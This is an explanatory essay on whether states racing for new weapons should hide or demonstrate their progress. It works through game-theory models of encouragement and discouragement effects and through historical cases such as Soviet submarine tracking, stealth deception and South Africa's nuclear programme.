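# Secrecy and demonstrations in military technology races

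## What states keep secret in a technology race, and what a demonstration reveals

States that compete to be first with a powerful new weapon must decide how much of their progress to reveal. They can work in secret, or they can test, launch, publish or sell what they have made. A demonstration is any act that shows others that a capability exists or that someone could build it; a proof of concept is an early form. In response, a rival may speed up, perhaps cutting corners on safety to catch up, or it may give up.

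One argument for secrecy is that the news of a success is enough to draw rivals in, even without stolen blueprints. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that states seeking power have a strong incentive to hide what they can do, "as even proof-of-concept demonstrations could lead to increased competition". Their example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran in closed cities that most maps left out and ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter. The example shows how far one state went to hide its work, but not whether rivals would have worked harder had they known. The paper relies on a citation for that claim.

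To support the claim that demonstrations increase competition, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019), which is about inventors, not states. It models prize contests such as the Netflix Prize, which rewarded a 10% improvement on the company's own algorithm. When one contestant makes progress, the others grow more confident that the goal is within reach and try harder, which is the encouragement effect. But they also learn that they are behind and less likely to win, so they try less. Bimpikis and colleagues call this the "competition effect", but "discouragement effect" is clearer here because it reduces competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the model in their introduction, for the point that racers who find themselves far behind may cede the prize. The model supports the claim that demonstrations increase competition only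 where encouragement outweighs discouragement.

### Races for a new capability and races for more of an old one

A technology race is a competition to be first with a new capability. It differs from a build-up, in which states build more of a weapon they already know how to make. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) made a related distinction between quantitative races, in which states expand their existing forces, and qualitative races, in which they replace those forces with a new and more effective kind. Germany's army bill of 1880, which added 25,000 men in response to military reforms in neighbouring countries, was part of a quantitative race. The French navy's move to steam was part of a qualitative race, in which France launched a screw-propelled battleship in 1850 that was better than any ship in the British fleet, and Britain took two years to launch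 one that matched it.

States racing for a new technology may not know whether anyone can achieve it, whereas states building up existing weapons, such as battleships of the same class, know that more can be built. One side's success in a technology race can therefore show the other that the technology is possible, as well as reveal what its rival can do. The stakes can also shift suddenly. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the United States began in the early 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have deprived Soviet nuclear weapons of much of their value.

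A military build-up wastes money and may end in war. A technology race carries the same risks, and the work itself can also go wrong, as when a pathogen escapes from a weapons laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on such accidents, which harm the winner and the loser alike, and have in mind future races for advanced AI and engineered pathogens.

### Five things a state can hide

"Secrecy" is too coarse a word for what a racing state does. It can keep at least five things from its rivals, and it can keep some of them while giving away others:

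1. Existence: that it has a programme at all.
2. Feasibility: that the goal is reachable, at a cost that some state would be willing to pay.
3. Progress: how far the programme has got, and how fast it is moving.
4. Method: the designs, materials and manufacturing steps that make the thing work.
5. Deployment: how many working weapons its forces have, where they are, and how soon they could use them.

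A state deciding whether to pursue a weapon needs to know whether it can be built at an acceptable cost, and physics alone may not settle that. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. A physicist who believed the upper figure could accept the physics of fission and still rule out a bomb as a weapon.

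The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, argued that the important secret was whether a thing could be done. He compared the scientist to a codebreaker, who most needs to know that the message is not gibberish. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is already some fifty per cent of the way to it. Wiener meant the fifty per cent as a figure of speech and offered no measurement for it. On his view, the United States gave away the one atomic secret it might have kept when it let the world know that a bomb was possible, and capable scientists would need "merely a few years anywhere in the world" to work out the rest. He also scorned the belief that American "know-how" was a lasting possession. That is a claim about method, and one can accept his point about feasibility while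 thinking that he underestimated how hard methods are to reproduce.

Officials have to decide which specific details to classify. The US Department of Defense's manual for this purpose (DoD, 2025) lists dozens that may need protection, including a programme's milestones, the composition of materials, the stockpile on hand, tactical deployment, and the dates and results of tests. For details of method, it suggests asking how much sooner the programme could have reached its goal if they had been available from the start. The more time they would have saved, the more a leak would help a rival.

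A single test can reveal some of these secrets much more fully than others. Suppose that country A has worked for six years on a laser meant to destroy missiles in flight, and then shoots down a target missile over the ocean, in full view of country B's ships and satellites. B now knows that the programme exists and, unless it suspects a trick, that a laser can do the job. It also knows that A has got at least this far, but it cannot tell whether the shot was the first success after thirty failures or a routine firing of a laser that has worked for two years. In the second case, those two years would be the deployment lag, the time between having a capability internally and rivals being able to see it. B may learn a little about A's method, perhaps the wavelength of the beam, but almost nothing about how A built a power supply small enough to put on a ship. It learns nothing about deployment,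 and A may have one prototype or fifty.

Other demonstrations reveal different information. A scientific paper may disclose a method without showing whether an army is using it. A parade of launchers shows how many a state can display, but not whether they hold working missiles.

When a state hides something, its rival guesses. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more men than theirs. In 1909 Britain built four extra battleships because it suspected that Germany was exceeding its announced programme, which later proved untrue. Huntington nevertheless held that an arms race requires some information about a rival's arms, since no government can match forces that it knows nothing about. Secrecy might therefore prevent a race if it is complete, but feed one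 if a rumour gets through.

### How racers learn and choose

Researchers' models of these races rest on a few ideas from probability and game theory, and the laser example can illustrate most of them.

Country B has its own laser programme. Its feasibility belief, the probability it gives to the goal being reachable at all, starts at 50% in this example. If the goal is reachable, B's engineers have some chance of a breakthrough in each period they work. The arrival rate measures that chance per unit of time, so a rate of 0.2 a year means one breakthrough every five years on average.

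Now let five years pass without success. If the laser is feasible, a dry spell that long had a probability of about 37%; if it is not feasible, the dry spell was certain. B should therefore lower its belief, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. With a prior belief $p$, and evidence that turns up with probability $a$ if the goal is feasible and $b$ if it is not, the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

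In this example, B's belief that the laser is feasible is now about 27%, and its government may well be considering closing the programme. If A then fires its laser and B fully trusts what it saw, B's belief jumps to 100%. The jump is smaller if B thinks A might have staged the shot. For example, if B judges that it would see such a display with probability 90% if the laser is feasible and 10% if it is not, its belief rises from 27% to about 77%. By this arithmetic, a demonstration matters most to a rival that had begun to doubt. A rival already at 95% has little left to learn about feasibility, though it may learn a good deal about its position in the race.

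The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the laggard in a race. Information about capability is private when each racer knows only its own, and public when each knows both. This information is distinct from a feasibility belief, which concerns whether the goal can be reached at all. Two states can know exactly how their programmes compare and both doubt that the goal is reachable, or both be sure that it is reachable without knowing who is ahead. A single test may change both what states know about the gap and what they believe about feasibility, which makes its effect hard to predict.

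How a racer uses its knowledge depends on what it expects the other to do. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each racer, in which neither could do better by changing only its own plan. The racers can be in equilibrium even if both would prefer a slower, safer race, because neither would gain by slowing down alone.

The danger comes from the safety-performance tradeoff, because effort a state spends on making the technology safer is effort it can't spend on winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the physicist Edward Teller, who feared during the Manhattan Project that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and, by their account, urged the American government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. Delaying would have made the project safer but lost time in the race against Germany.

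The temptation to cut corners on safety depends on decisiveness, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, two equally capable states each start with a 50% chance of winning. If one gives up a tenth of the effort that full safety would require, its chance rises to 52.5% when decisiveness is 1 and to 73% when decisiveness is 10.

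States also accept more risk of an accident to avoid losing when their enmity toward a rival is greater. Enmity is how much a racer loses if its rival wins safely instead. If a disaster is worth 0 to a racer and its own safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 at the highest enmity and almost 1 at very low enmity.

### Where the two positions part

Advocates of secrecy argue that a leader's silence keeps rivals unsure about the goal, ignorant of the method and without countermeasures. Others answer that a rival who sees a strong lead may drop out or hesitate to challenge the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as attempts to deter in this way. Governments take both arguments seriously. DoD, for example, suggests that its officials ask whether news of an achievement would spur another country to speed up,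 and also whether a weapon's performance should be publicised "as a show of force".

The disagreement is about three questions, and a state could welcome the answer to one but not to another.

A demonstration may encourage rivals to speed up or discourage them, and the size of the gap probably matters a great deal. Koubi (1998) concluded in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* that countries put the most resources into a new weapon when they are level, and that leader and laggard both tend to intensify their efforts as the laggard catches up. If so, a test that reveals a close race should provoke more effort than one that reveals a gap too large to close.

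A state that knows its rival's position may shift effort from safety to performance, even if it works no faster overall. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending largely on decisiveness. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

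Secrecy may make restraint harder. Rivals might agree to forgo a technology, or to practise pacing, which means developing it only as fast as safety work advances. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This requires the leader to give up some secrecy, and it is unlikely to keep sharing unless it can tell whether the laggard has stopped.

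## The case for hiding a capability

Advocates of concealment argue that a rival who learns of a weapon could repair the weakness it exploits, hold out for a better bargain, attack the programme before it is finished, or change its own line of research. Some of these dangers arise mainly once a weapon is in service, and others only while it is unfinished.

### Weapons that stop working once a rival understands them

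A new tank still works if an opponent learns about it, but some weapons depend on a weakness that the opponent has not noticed, and may be worthless once it does. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these "clandestine capabilities". One of its examples is an alleged American method of disabling North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic attack. If North Korea understood which flaws the method exploited, it could fix them, and the method might no longer work.

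*Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20) argues that a state's choice depends largely on uniqueness, meaning whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and on the rival's responsiveness, meaning how readily it could remove the weakness that the capability exploits. Austin Long explained how the two combine in the journal's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A state should most closely guard a capability that has no substitute and that the rival could defeat with a few lines of new code. It can show one of several similar tools if the rival would need years to respond. In mixed cases, such as a unique capability that is slow to counter, much depends on an estimate of how long the rival would take to fix the weakness.

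Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two episodes from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet command and control, including of nuclear forces. The United States had good reason to keep it secret, because it might have given a great advantage in a war and the Soviet Union could probably have closed the gaps fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Disclosure risked less here because the ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were likely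 to resist an overhaul.

Their main historical case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Long told the International Security podcast that in the 1960s the tracking gave the United States warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which it had few other ways to get. The United States expected the Soviet navy to counter the tracking easily once it found out, so it kept the capability secret. John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets. The Soviet Union then built missiles with a much longer range and kept its submarines near home, where its own forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

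It is hard to tell how much of this the leak caused. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, explains the same Soviet retreat without mentioning spies, attributing it to longer missile ranges, better Western methods of hunting submarines, and the Soviet navy's long-standing preference for fighting on the defensive. If Holmes is right, secrecy could at best have postponed the retreat.

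By the 1980s the United States had regained much of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and its admirals said so openly to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines whatever it learned. The American capability was much the same as before, but the case for hiding it was weaker because the Soviet Union now seemed less able to respond.

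In Long's view, revealing such a capability in a crisis is unlikely to achieve much. A rival that backs down can fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the other side has used the pause to secure a settlement. In a major war, a state fighting for its survival will use what it has, so the question of whether to reveal the capability hardly arises.

A state may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union see that stealth was real but planted misleading details about it. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, according to Green and Long. This is weak evidence that the deception worked, because stealth was hard to counter anyway. Still, the example suggests that the risk of countermeasures justifies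 hiding how a weapon works much more often than hiding that it exists.

Complete secrecy also has military drawbacks. Holmes points out that crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly in combat. Planners have a similar problem. Green and Long report that in American war games, players without the right clearance encounter secret weapons as "magic pixie dust" that they must trust to work.

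This reason for secrecy applies most strongly to a finished weapon, but it also applies during development. If a weapon takes ten years to build and a rival learns in the third year which weakness it will exploit, the rival has seven years to develop a countermeasure and may have it ready before the weapon enters service.

### Bargaining with a rival that has to guess

What a state can gain in bargaining over territory, trade and influence depends partly on how strong its rival believes it to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit Kydd's (2000) model of arming and bargaining with showing that states whose rivals think them weak tend to arm in private, to get better terms. They also cite a model by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) in which states choose whether to disclose their capabilities, and prefer to keep them private even when this raises the risk of war.

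Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* supports secrecy less than its citation suggests. In the model, a state's rival doesn't know how much military spending the state can sustain. A poor state can therefore bluff by making the demand a rich one would make, and it gains if its rival believes it. If the rival refuses, both sides arm, and their spending exposes the bluff by showing which of them can keep it up. They then settle without a war. Kydd concludes that arms races may even make war less likely, partly by reducing uncertainty.

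Meirowitz and Sartori's result is closer to the case for hiding a weapon. A hypothetical dispute shows why a state might accept a greater risk of war. Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A has a secret weapon. A would win a war with probability 60% if the weapon works and 30% if it is a dud. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to A with a working weapon and 20 with a dud.

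B makes an offer, which A can accept or answer with war. If B can see the weapon, it offers A exactly what A would get by fighting, and there is no war. If B cannot see it, offering 50 always avoids war, but gives A 30 more than necessary if the weapon is a dud. Offering 20 avoids that loss, but starts a war if the weapon works, which leaves B 20 worse off than if it had offered 50. B should therefore offer 50 only when it is more than 60% sure that the weapon works.

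When B is that confident, A collects 50 even with a dud. When B is less confident, it offers 20. A accepts this offer if it has a dud. If the weapon works, A fights, which is worth 50 to it on average, the same amount an informed B would have offered. In this example, A never loses by hiding its strength and sometimes gains 30. Secrecy makes war possible, but B bears the whole expected loss from it.

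A has no reason to show a working weapon because B makes the only offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If A could claim a share of that saving, it would want to show a working weapon, and B would start to treat silence as a sign that the weapon doesn't work. Silence is more ambiguous when strong states also have reasons to stay silent, for instance because the weapon would stop working once B understood it. The risk of countermeasures can therefore help a state without a working weapon to bluff.

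The two models deal with states that accumulate weapons of a known kind. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat a race for a new technology as bargaining over shares, because the winner may suddenly gain a great deal of power. The bargaining motive is clearest when a weapon is already in service and the rival can only estimate how good it is. An unfinished project helps its owner in bargaining only if the rival thinks it is finished or soon will be.

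### Finishing before a stronger state intervenes

A weaker state building a new weapon has a more urgent reason to keep it secret. If the weapon would shift the balance of power, a stronger rival may attack or impose sanctions before it is finished. This danger ends almost entirely once the weapon exists, because an attacker might then have to face it. At that point the owner may prefer to reveal the weapon to potential attackers.

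Bas and Coe (2016) modelled a strong state that receives imperfect intelligence about a weaker state's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the strong state's estimate of the time left until completion predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming. A strong state can wait if a programme is ten years from success, because the programme may fail on its own and a later strike would do as well, but it may have no later opportunity if success is six months away.

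A state in this position should care more about hiding its progress than about hiding that it has a programme. But secrecy can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, because a rival that cannot see how far the work has got may overestimate it and bomb a laboratory that was years from producing anything.

South Africa's nuclear programme fits part of this pattern. In 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament that South African scientists had found a new process for enriching uranium, and no crisis followed. In August 1977 Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, and the United States, France and other governments pressed South Africa not to test. They had known for years that it could probably make the material for a bomb, but they became alarmed when it seemed close to exploding one.

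South Africa abandoned the test but kept building weapons in secret, and its choice of design made this easier. It built gun-type fission devices, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The design is so simple that the United States dropped a bomb of this type on Hiroshima without a full test first. A more complex design might have required a test, which would have revealed the weapon.

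South Africa had six finished nuclear devices when it decided to give them up. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told the public nothing until President F. W. de Klerk addressed parliament in March 1993. De Klerk said the plan had been to keep the weapons secret unless the situation in southern Africa became grave, and then to tell a major power such as the United States in confidence, in the hope that it would step in.

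It is unclear how much South Africa gained by keeping its nuclear weapons secret. Foreign governments suspected the program throughout. Secrecy could not have prevented the mandatory arms embargo that the United Nations Security Council imposed in November 1977, which was largely a response to apartheid. But it did deny other governments proof, which left them free not to act on their suspicions.

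### Leaving a rival on the wrong line of research

News of a breakthrough can help a rival plan its own work, even if the rival learns nothing about how the breakthrough came about. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models this with two firms racing to develop a product. Each can develop it directly with an old technology or research a new one that would make development faster. The paper's example is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which some firms used viral vectors, a technology used in earlier outbreaks, and others worked on mRNA, which had not yet been put to practical use.

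Suppose development with the old technology takes ten years on average, while finding the new technology takes five and development with it takes another two. Both firms begin with research because that plan takes seven years instead of ten. After a while, firm A finds the new technology.

If firm B learns that A has found the new technology, B does better to switch at once to the old technology, which gives it about a 17% chance of winning. Kim and Poggi call this switch the fall-back strategy. If B continues its research instead, it has a 29% chance of finding the new technology before A finishes the product, and after that an even chance of winning, so it wins about 14% of the time. If A says nothing, B continues its research, and A wins 86% of the time instead of 83%.

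B will not learn whether A has the new technology just by waiting. As the years pass, A has had longer to find it, but if A had found it, A would probably have finished the product by now. With these numbers, B's estimate of the probability that A has the technology never rises above 40%, and B would need to be about 60% sure for switching to be worthwhile.

The general condition uses the arrival rates of each kind of success. Let $\lambda_L$ be the rate of development with the old technology, $\lambda_H$ the rate with the new one, and $\mu$ the rate at which research finds the new one. The model's threshold is

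$$\lambda^* = \mu\lambda_H\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_L} - \frac{1}{\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda_H}\right).$$

Research is worthwhile as long as the rival is likely to finish at a rate below $\lambda^*$. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.3 a year and a rival known to have the new technology finishes at a rate of 0.5, so B should switch. If the new technology were so easy to find that $\lambda^*$ exceeded $\lambda_H$, B would continue its research whatever it heard. If $\lambda^*$ were below $\lambda_L$, neither firm would have started research. News of a discovery therefore changes B's plans only when $\lambda^*$ is between $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_H$, and A can gain only in that range by misleading B about which plan is best.

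Instead of keeping the new technology secret, A can patent it and license it to B. With both firms using it, the race ends sooner and costs less. But A can charge only what B will pay to avoid being left with the old technology, and an informed B would limit its loss by switching to the old technology at once. In the example, licensing saves A about 1.4 years of running costs compared with concealment, while concealment is worth an extra 2.4% of the prize. The saving is the same for any prize, but the value of the 2.4% grows with the prize, so A does better to hide its discovery once the prize exceeds 58 years of a firm's running costs. Large rewards therefore favour concealment, and Kim and Poggi note that Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rivals can copy whatever a firm discloses.

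The figure of 58 is based on the assumption that a firm which finds the technology independently can always keep using it, even after its rival patents it. This right is called a prior-use defence. Where the defence is weak, a firm that keeps its discovery secret may lose the right to use it, which makes disclosure more attractive.

States have a stronger reason than firms to keep discoveries secret. No patent office can stop a government from using a weapon technology it developed itself, and military rivals seldom sell each other licences. If A could not collect a fee in this example, it would do better to hide its discovery whenever the prize was large enough to make the race worth entering. However, this extends a model about firms, and the benefit can be modest. Here, hiding the discovery raises A's chance of winning by less than three percentage points.

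Concealment also delays the result. The two firms would finish in 3.5 years on average if they shared the new technology as soon as either found it, compared with 4.2 years if both hide it. Kim and Poggi count the delay as a loss to society, as it would be for a vaccine. For a dangerous weapon, some delay might be welcome, particularly if the racers used the extra time to make the weapon safer, but they have no reason to do so in the model.

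This motive applies only to unfinished projects, since a rival's choice of method no longer matters once someone has won. It also depends on Kim and Poggi's assumption that both firms know from the start that both technologies work. Under that assumption, B learns from A's success only that it has fallen behind, and it moves away from the research that A has completed. Many weapons programmes do not meet this condition. A state pursuing an untried weapon does not know whether it will work, so the leader has a further reason to hide its result, because showing it would reveal to the laggard that the weapon is possible.

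## How proof that a thing is possible can bring a rival into the race

A leader that shows an untried weapon is possible both encourages and discourages its rival. One can use the model by Bimpikis and colleagues to calculate which effect is stronger.

### Two racers and a goal that may be out of reach

Two competitors race for a prize. Each must first complete a proof of concept, which may be impossible, and then turn it into a finished product, which is certain to work if the proof of concept does. Bimpikis and colleagues call these Stage A and Stage B. The model has six quantities:

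- $p$, a competitor's feasibility belief about the proof of concept
- $\lambda$, the arrival rate of the proof of concept, if it is achievable, for a competitor working at full effort
- $\mu$, the arrival rate of the finished product for a competitor that has the proof of concept
- $c$, the cost of a year's work at full effort
- $R$, the prize for finishing first
- $r$, the discount rate, which makes a payoff worth less the later it comes

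The loser gets nothing, and either competitor can stop work at any time. Each sees its own progress but learns of its rival's partial progress only through an announcement, which it can trust.

Suppose two states race for a weapon with $c = 1$, $\lambda = 2$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$. If the weapon is feasible, a state needs half a year on average to reach the proof of concept and another two years to finish. A year's work costs 1, so a prize of 4 is worth four years of running costs. These numbers are only illustrative.

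Take first a state that thinks it is the only one trying. If it had the proof of concept, its position would be worth $(\mu R - c)/(\mu + r)$, which is 1.67 when the prize is 4. It keeps looking for the proof of concept as long as

$$p\lambda\,\frac{\mu R-c}{\mu+r}\ \ge\ c.$$

The left side is the expected gain from a year's work at the current belief $p$, and the right side is the cost of that work. As months pass without success, $p$ falls by Bayes' rule, which lowers the expected gain. A state that starts with a belief of 50% quits after about five months, when its belief reaches 30%. By its own estimate, there is then a 30% chance that it is giving up on something that would have worked.

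Now a rival announces a proof of concept. The state's belief jumps to 100%, but its prospects are not as good as they would have been alone. Even if it completes its own proof of concept, it will face a rival that is just as close to the finished weapon. Either may finish first, so the race ends at a rate of $2\mu$ instead of $\mu$, and the state's position at that point is worth only $(\mu R - c)/(2\mu + r)$, or 0.91. The laggard races on if

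$$\lambda\,\frac{\mu R-c}{2\mu+r}\ \ge\ c, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad R\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\mu}\left(1+\frac{2\mu+r}{\lambda}\right).$$

With these numbers, the prize must be at least 3.1. It is 4, so the state reopens its programme. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that a competitor that has stopped work will resume after such news when the prize just meets this threshold. The announcement would also bring in a state that had never started because its belief had been below 30% all along.

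The two conditions also show the size of each effect. The announcement raises $p$ to 1, which is the encouragement effect, and replaces $\mu + r$ with $2\mu + r$, which is the discouragement effect. In the example, a state that thinks it is alone must believe the technology is at least 30% likely to be possible to keep working. A laggard needs a belief of at least 55%, nearly twice as high, but the announcement raises its belief to 100%, which is more than enough.

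A smaller prize reverses the result. With $R = 2.8$, a state that thinks it is alone must be at least 75% sure the technology is feasible to continue. If it starts at 90%, it will work for about six and a half months without success before quitting. Once it knows it is behind, it would need to be 138% sure, which is impossible, so it quits as soon as it hears of its rival's success, even though that success proves the technology is feasible.

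### Whether the leader gains by announcing

With a prize of 4, a leader whose rival has already quit can expect a payoff of 1.67 if it keeps its proof of concept secret. If it announces the proof, the rival returns and wins two times in five, and the leader's expected payoff falls to 1.08. The weapon also arrives sooner, after an average of 1.2 years instead of 2, because both states are working on it.

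Keeping quiet can be better for the leader even if its rival has not quit yet. A leader that succeeded on the first day would have an expected payoff of 1.28 from keeping quiet, because a rival that thinks it is alone may fail for five months and then leave the race. But with a prize of 2.8, the same leader would do better to announce its success. Its expected payoff would be 0.67 if the news made the rival quit at once, and only 0.49 if it kept quiet while the rival went on trying.

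Bimpikis and colleagues study this choice from the viewpoint of a sponsor who wants to learn of partial progress and pass it on. When feasibility is in doubt and the final prize is large enough to keep a laggard in the race once it learns of the leader's progress, the sponsor has to pay competitors to reveal their progress. The payment must cover what the leader loses when its rival stays in the race. With a prize of 4, the payment is up to 0.58, or about seven months of running costs. It is smaller if the leader suspects that its rival also has a proof of concept, because the leader then has less to lose by revealing its own. Nobody pays states to reveal their progress in this way, so a state in the leader's position would stay silent.

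Bimpikis and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a race in which everyone knows that the goal is reachable. A competitor that completes the first stage then announces it at once, without payment, because the news makes its rival quit. But they assume in this case that the prize is too small to keep a competitor in the race once it knows it is behind. With a larger prize, the rival would learn only that it was behind, and would carry on anyway.

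The result therefore depends on the size of the prize as much as on doubt. In the example with a prize of 2.8, the states doubt that the goal is feasible, but the leader still does better to announce. A demonstration brings a rival in only if the rival had doubted the goal enough to stay out or give up, and if the prize is worth pursuing from behind. The general claim that proofs of concept increase competition leaves out the second condition.

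Bimpikis and colleagues expect the effect of revealing a success to change during a long race. Early on, racers are unsure whether the goal can be reached and laggards have plenty of time to catch up, so news of a success mainly encourages them. Near the end, little doubt remains and laggards have little time left, so the news mainly discourages them. A state following this logic would hide its first successes and show its later ones.

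### When a rival's silence is bad news

So far, this section has considered a state that knew nothing of its rival until a demonstration surprised it. Secrecy has a different effect when both states know they are in a race and know in advance whether they will see each other's results.

If each state sees everything the other does, it learns from the other's failures as well as its own. Suppose that both start out 50% confident that the technology is possible, and that neither succeeds in the first three months. A state that can see both failures lowers its confidence to 27%, while one that can see only its own lowers it to 37%. A rival's silence is evidence against the technology in an open race, because a success would have been visible, but it is only very weak evidence in a secret race.

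Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, describe a similar problem in patent law. Under a rule that gives the patent to whoever files first, inventors file promptly and their filings become public. An inventor who sees that nobody has filed may conclude that the invention is harder than it looked, and stop. The older American rule favoured whoever invented first, so inventors could safely delay filing, and the absence of filings was less discouraging. Halac and colleagues suggest that the older rule may therefore have produced more inventions when feasibility was in doubt. They infer this from their model and do not compare patent records.

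The same logic means that secrecy can prolong a race for a weapon that is impossible to build. In the example with a prize of 4, two states that know of each other but see no results would each work on such a weapon for a little over three months before quitting. This is less than the five months of a state that thinks it is alone, because each worries that the other may be ahead. In an open race, neither would work once its belief that the weapon is possible fell below 46%, and two programmes at full effort would reach that point in about two weeks.

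Visible failures are one reason. Another is that a state in an open race knows its rival will see any success and follow. A proof of concept is then worth 1.08 to the state instead of 1.67, so it must be more confident that the technology is possible for the search to be worthwhile.

Secrecy can make a dangerous weapon more likely to be built. A state that has succeeded may keep a discouraged rival out of the race by hiding its success, but if all racers expect successes to stay secret, they search for longer. In the example, the probability that some state eventually builds the weapon is about 32% if results are secret and at most 7% if they are open. Both figures allow for the 50% chance that the weapon is impossible. They depend heavily on a prize that makes following worthwhile, and a different prize could narrow the gap or reverse it.

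Bimpikis and colleagues prove a related result for contests. For the same expected spending on prizes, hiding partial progress makes it more likely that someone finishes. Announcing it shortens the wait if someone does, because the laggard never drops out while the leader is still working. The two contests also differ in their prizes. The secret contest has a single large prize, while the open one awards a prize for the proof of concept and a final prize just large enough to keep the laggard in. The result therefore applies to a sponsor who sets prizes and announcements together, whereas rival states don't jointly choose either.

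When everyone is certain that the goal is reachable, a rival's visible lack of progress becomes good news, since it means that nobody has pulled ahead. Under secrecy, each competitor grows more worried that the other has completed the first stage. In the equilibrium that Bimpikis and colleagues describe, both work at full effort for a while and then cut back, but neither quits. If $q$ is the probability that the rival is already ahead, effort falls to a fraction $q\mu/\lambda$ of the maximum. At that level $q$ stops rising, because the chance that the rival has just pulled ahead is offset by its continued failure to finish, which suggests that it has not.

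### Telling everyone at a set date

A sponsor can do better than constant openness or complete secrecy by imposing a silent period, during which it announces nothing about partial progress, and then revealing everything on a date set in advance. Until that date, competitors don't see each other's failures, so they lose hope more slowly. If one of them has succeeded by then, the news keeps the other in the race.

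Bimpikis and colleagues show that a well-timed silent period beats constant openness when both contests have the same expected budget and a final prize just large enough to keep the laggard competing. They prove that it also beats complete secrecy, but only if the second stage is very long compared with the first and competitors start with a low belief that the goal is achievable. Their simulations suggest that the advantage holds more widely.

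Real contests provide some evidence that competitors hide their progress. Netflix ran a public leaderboard where teams could post results at any time, but it awarded its progress prizes once a year, and most teams posted close to the yearly deadline. Bimpikis and colleagues interpret this as a silent period that the teams created for themselves. Teams that wanted to hide their progress would be expected to post late, but people also tend to finish work just before a deadline.

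The best schedule for disclosing progress evidently depends on the details of the contest. Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024), in *Dynamic Development Contests*, study a sponsor that wants a project finished quickly but cannot afford a prize large enough to achieve the shortest possible time. Its best policy is to disclose each change in the state of the race immediately with some probability, which stays constant or rises over time. Bimpikis and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that announcing on a fixed date worked better than announcing at random times with a constant rate.

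All of this advice is for a sponsor who wants the weapons race to succeed. Silent periods help that sponsor because they keep both competitors working for longer. A government or outside body that feared the weapon would have to do the opposite of what the advice recommends.

### A race with nothing to learn halfway

The encouragement effect in this model depends on partial progress, which lets a rival reveal a proof of concept while the prize can still be won. Halac and colleagues study contests with a single breakthrough and no intermediate step. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, a rival's success comes too late to encourage anyone. The only useful thing a contestant can learn during the race is that its rivals have failed so far.

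Secrecy would hide those failures, but Halac and colleagues show that it does not help when the winner takes all. A contestant who cannot see rivals' results must consider that one of them may already have won, which would make further work worthless. Immediate disclosure therefore does at least as well as any form of secrecy. Secrecy can produce more innovation only if the sponsor also divides the prize among everyone who succeeds by the deadline.

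With two contestants and a prize $w$, secrecy combined with equal shares beats an open contest in which the winner takes all when

$$\lambda\,\frac{w}{2} > c.$$

This condition holds when a contestant would keep working even if it knew that its only rival had already succeeded. The rival's success would prove that the goal was reachable, and half the prize would justify the effort. With $\lambda = 2$ and $c = 1$ as before, the whole prize must exceed 1. With more than two contestants, it is enough that each would still work for an equal share after all the others had succeeded.

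Many weapons are like a divided prize. A state that builds a powerful weapon second may gain less than if it had been first, but it can still deter the state that beat it. If coming second is worth enough, proof that the weapon works gives a rival a strong reason to build one, even though it has no chance of being first. In the Bimpikis model, by contrast, the laggard returns because it may overtake the leader.

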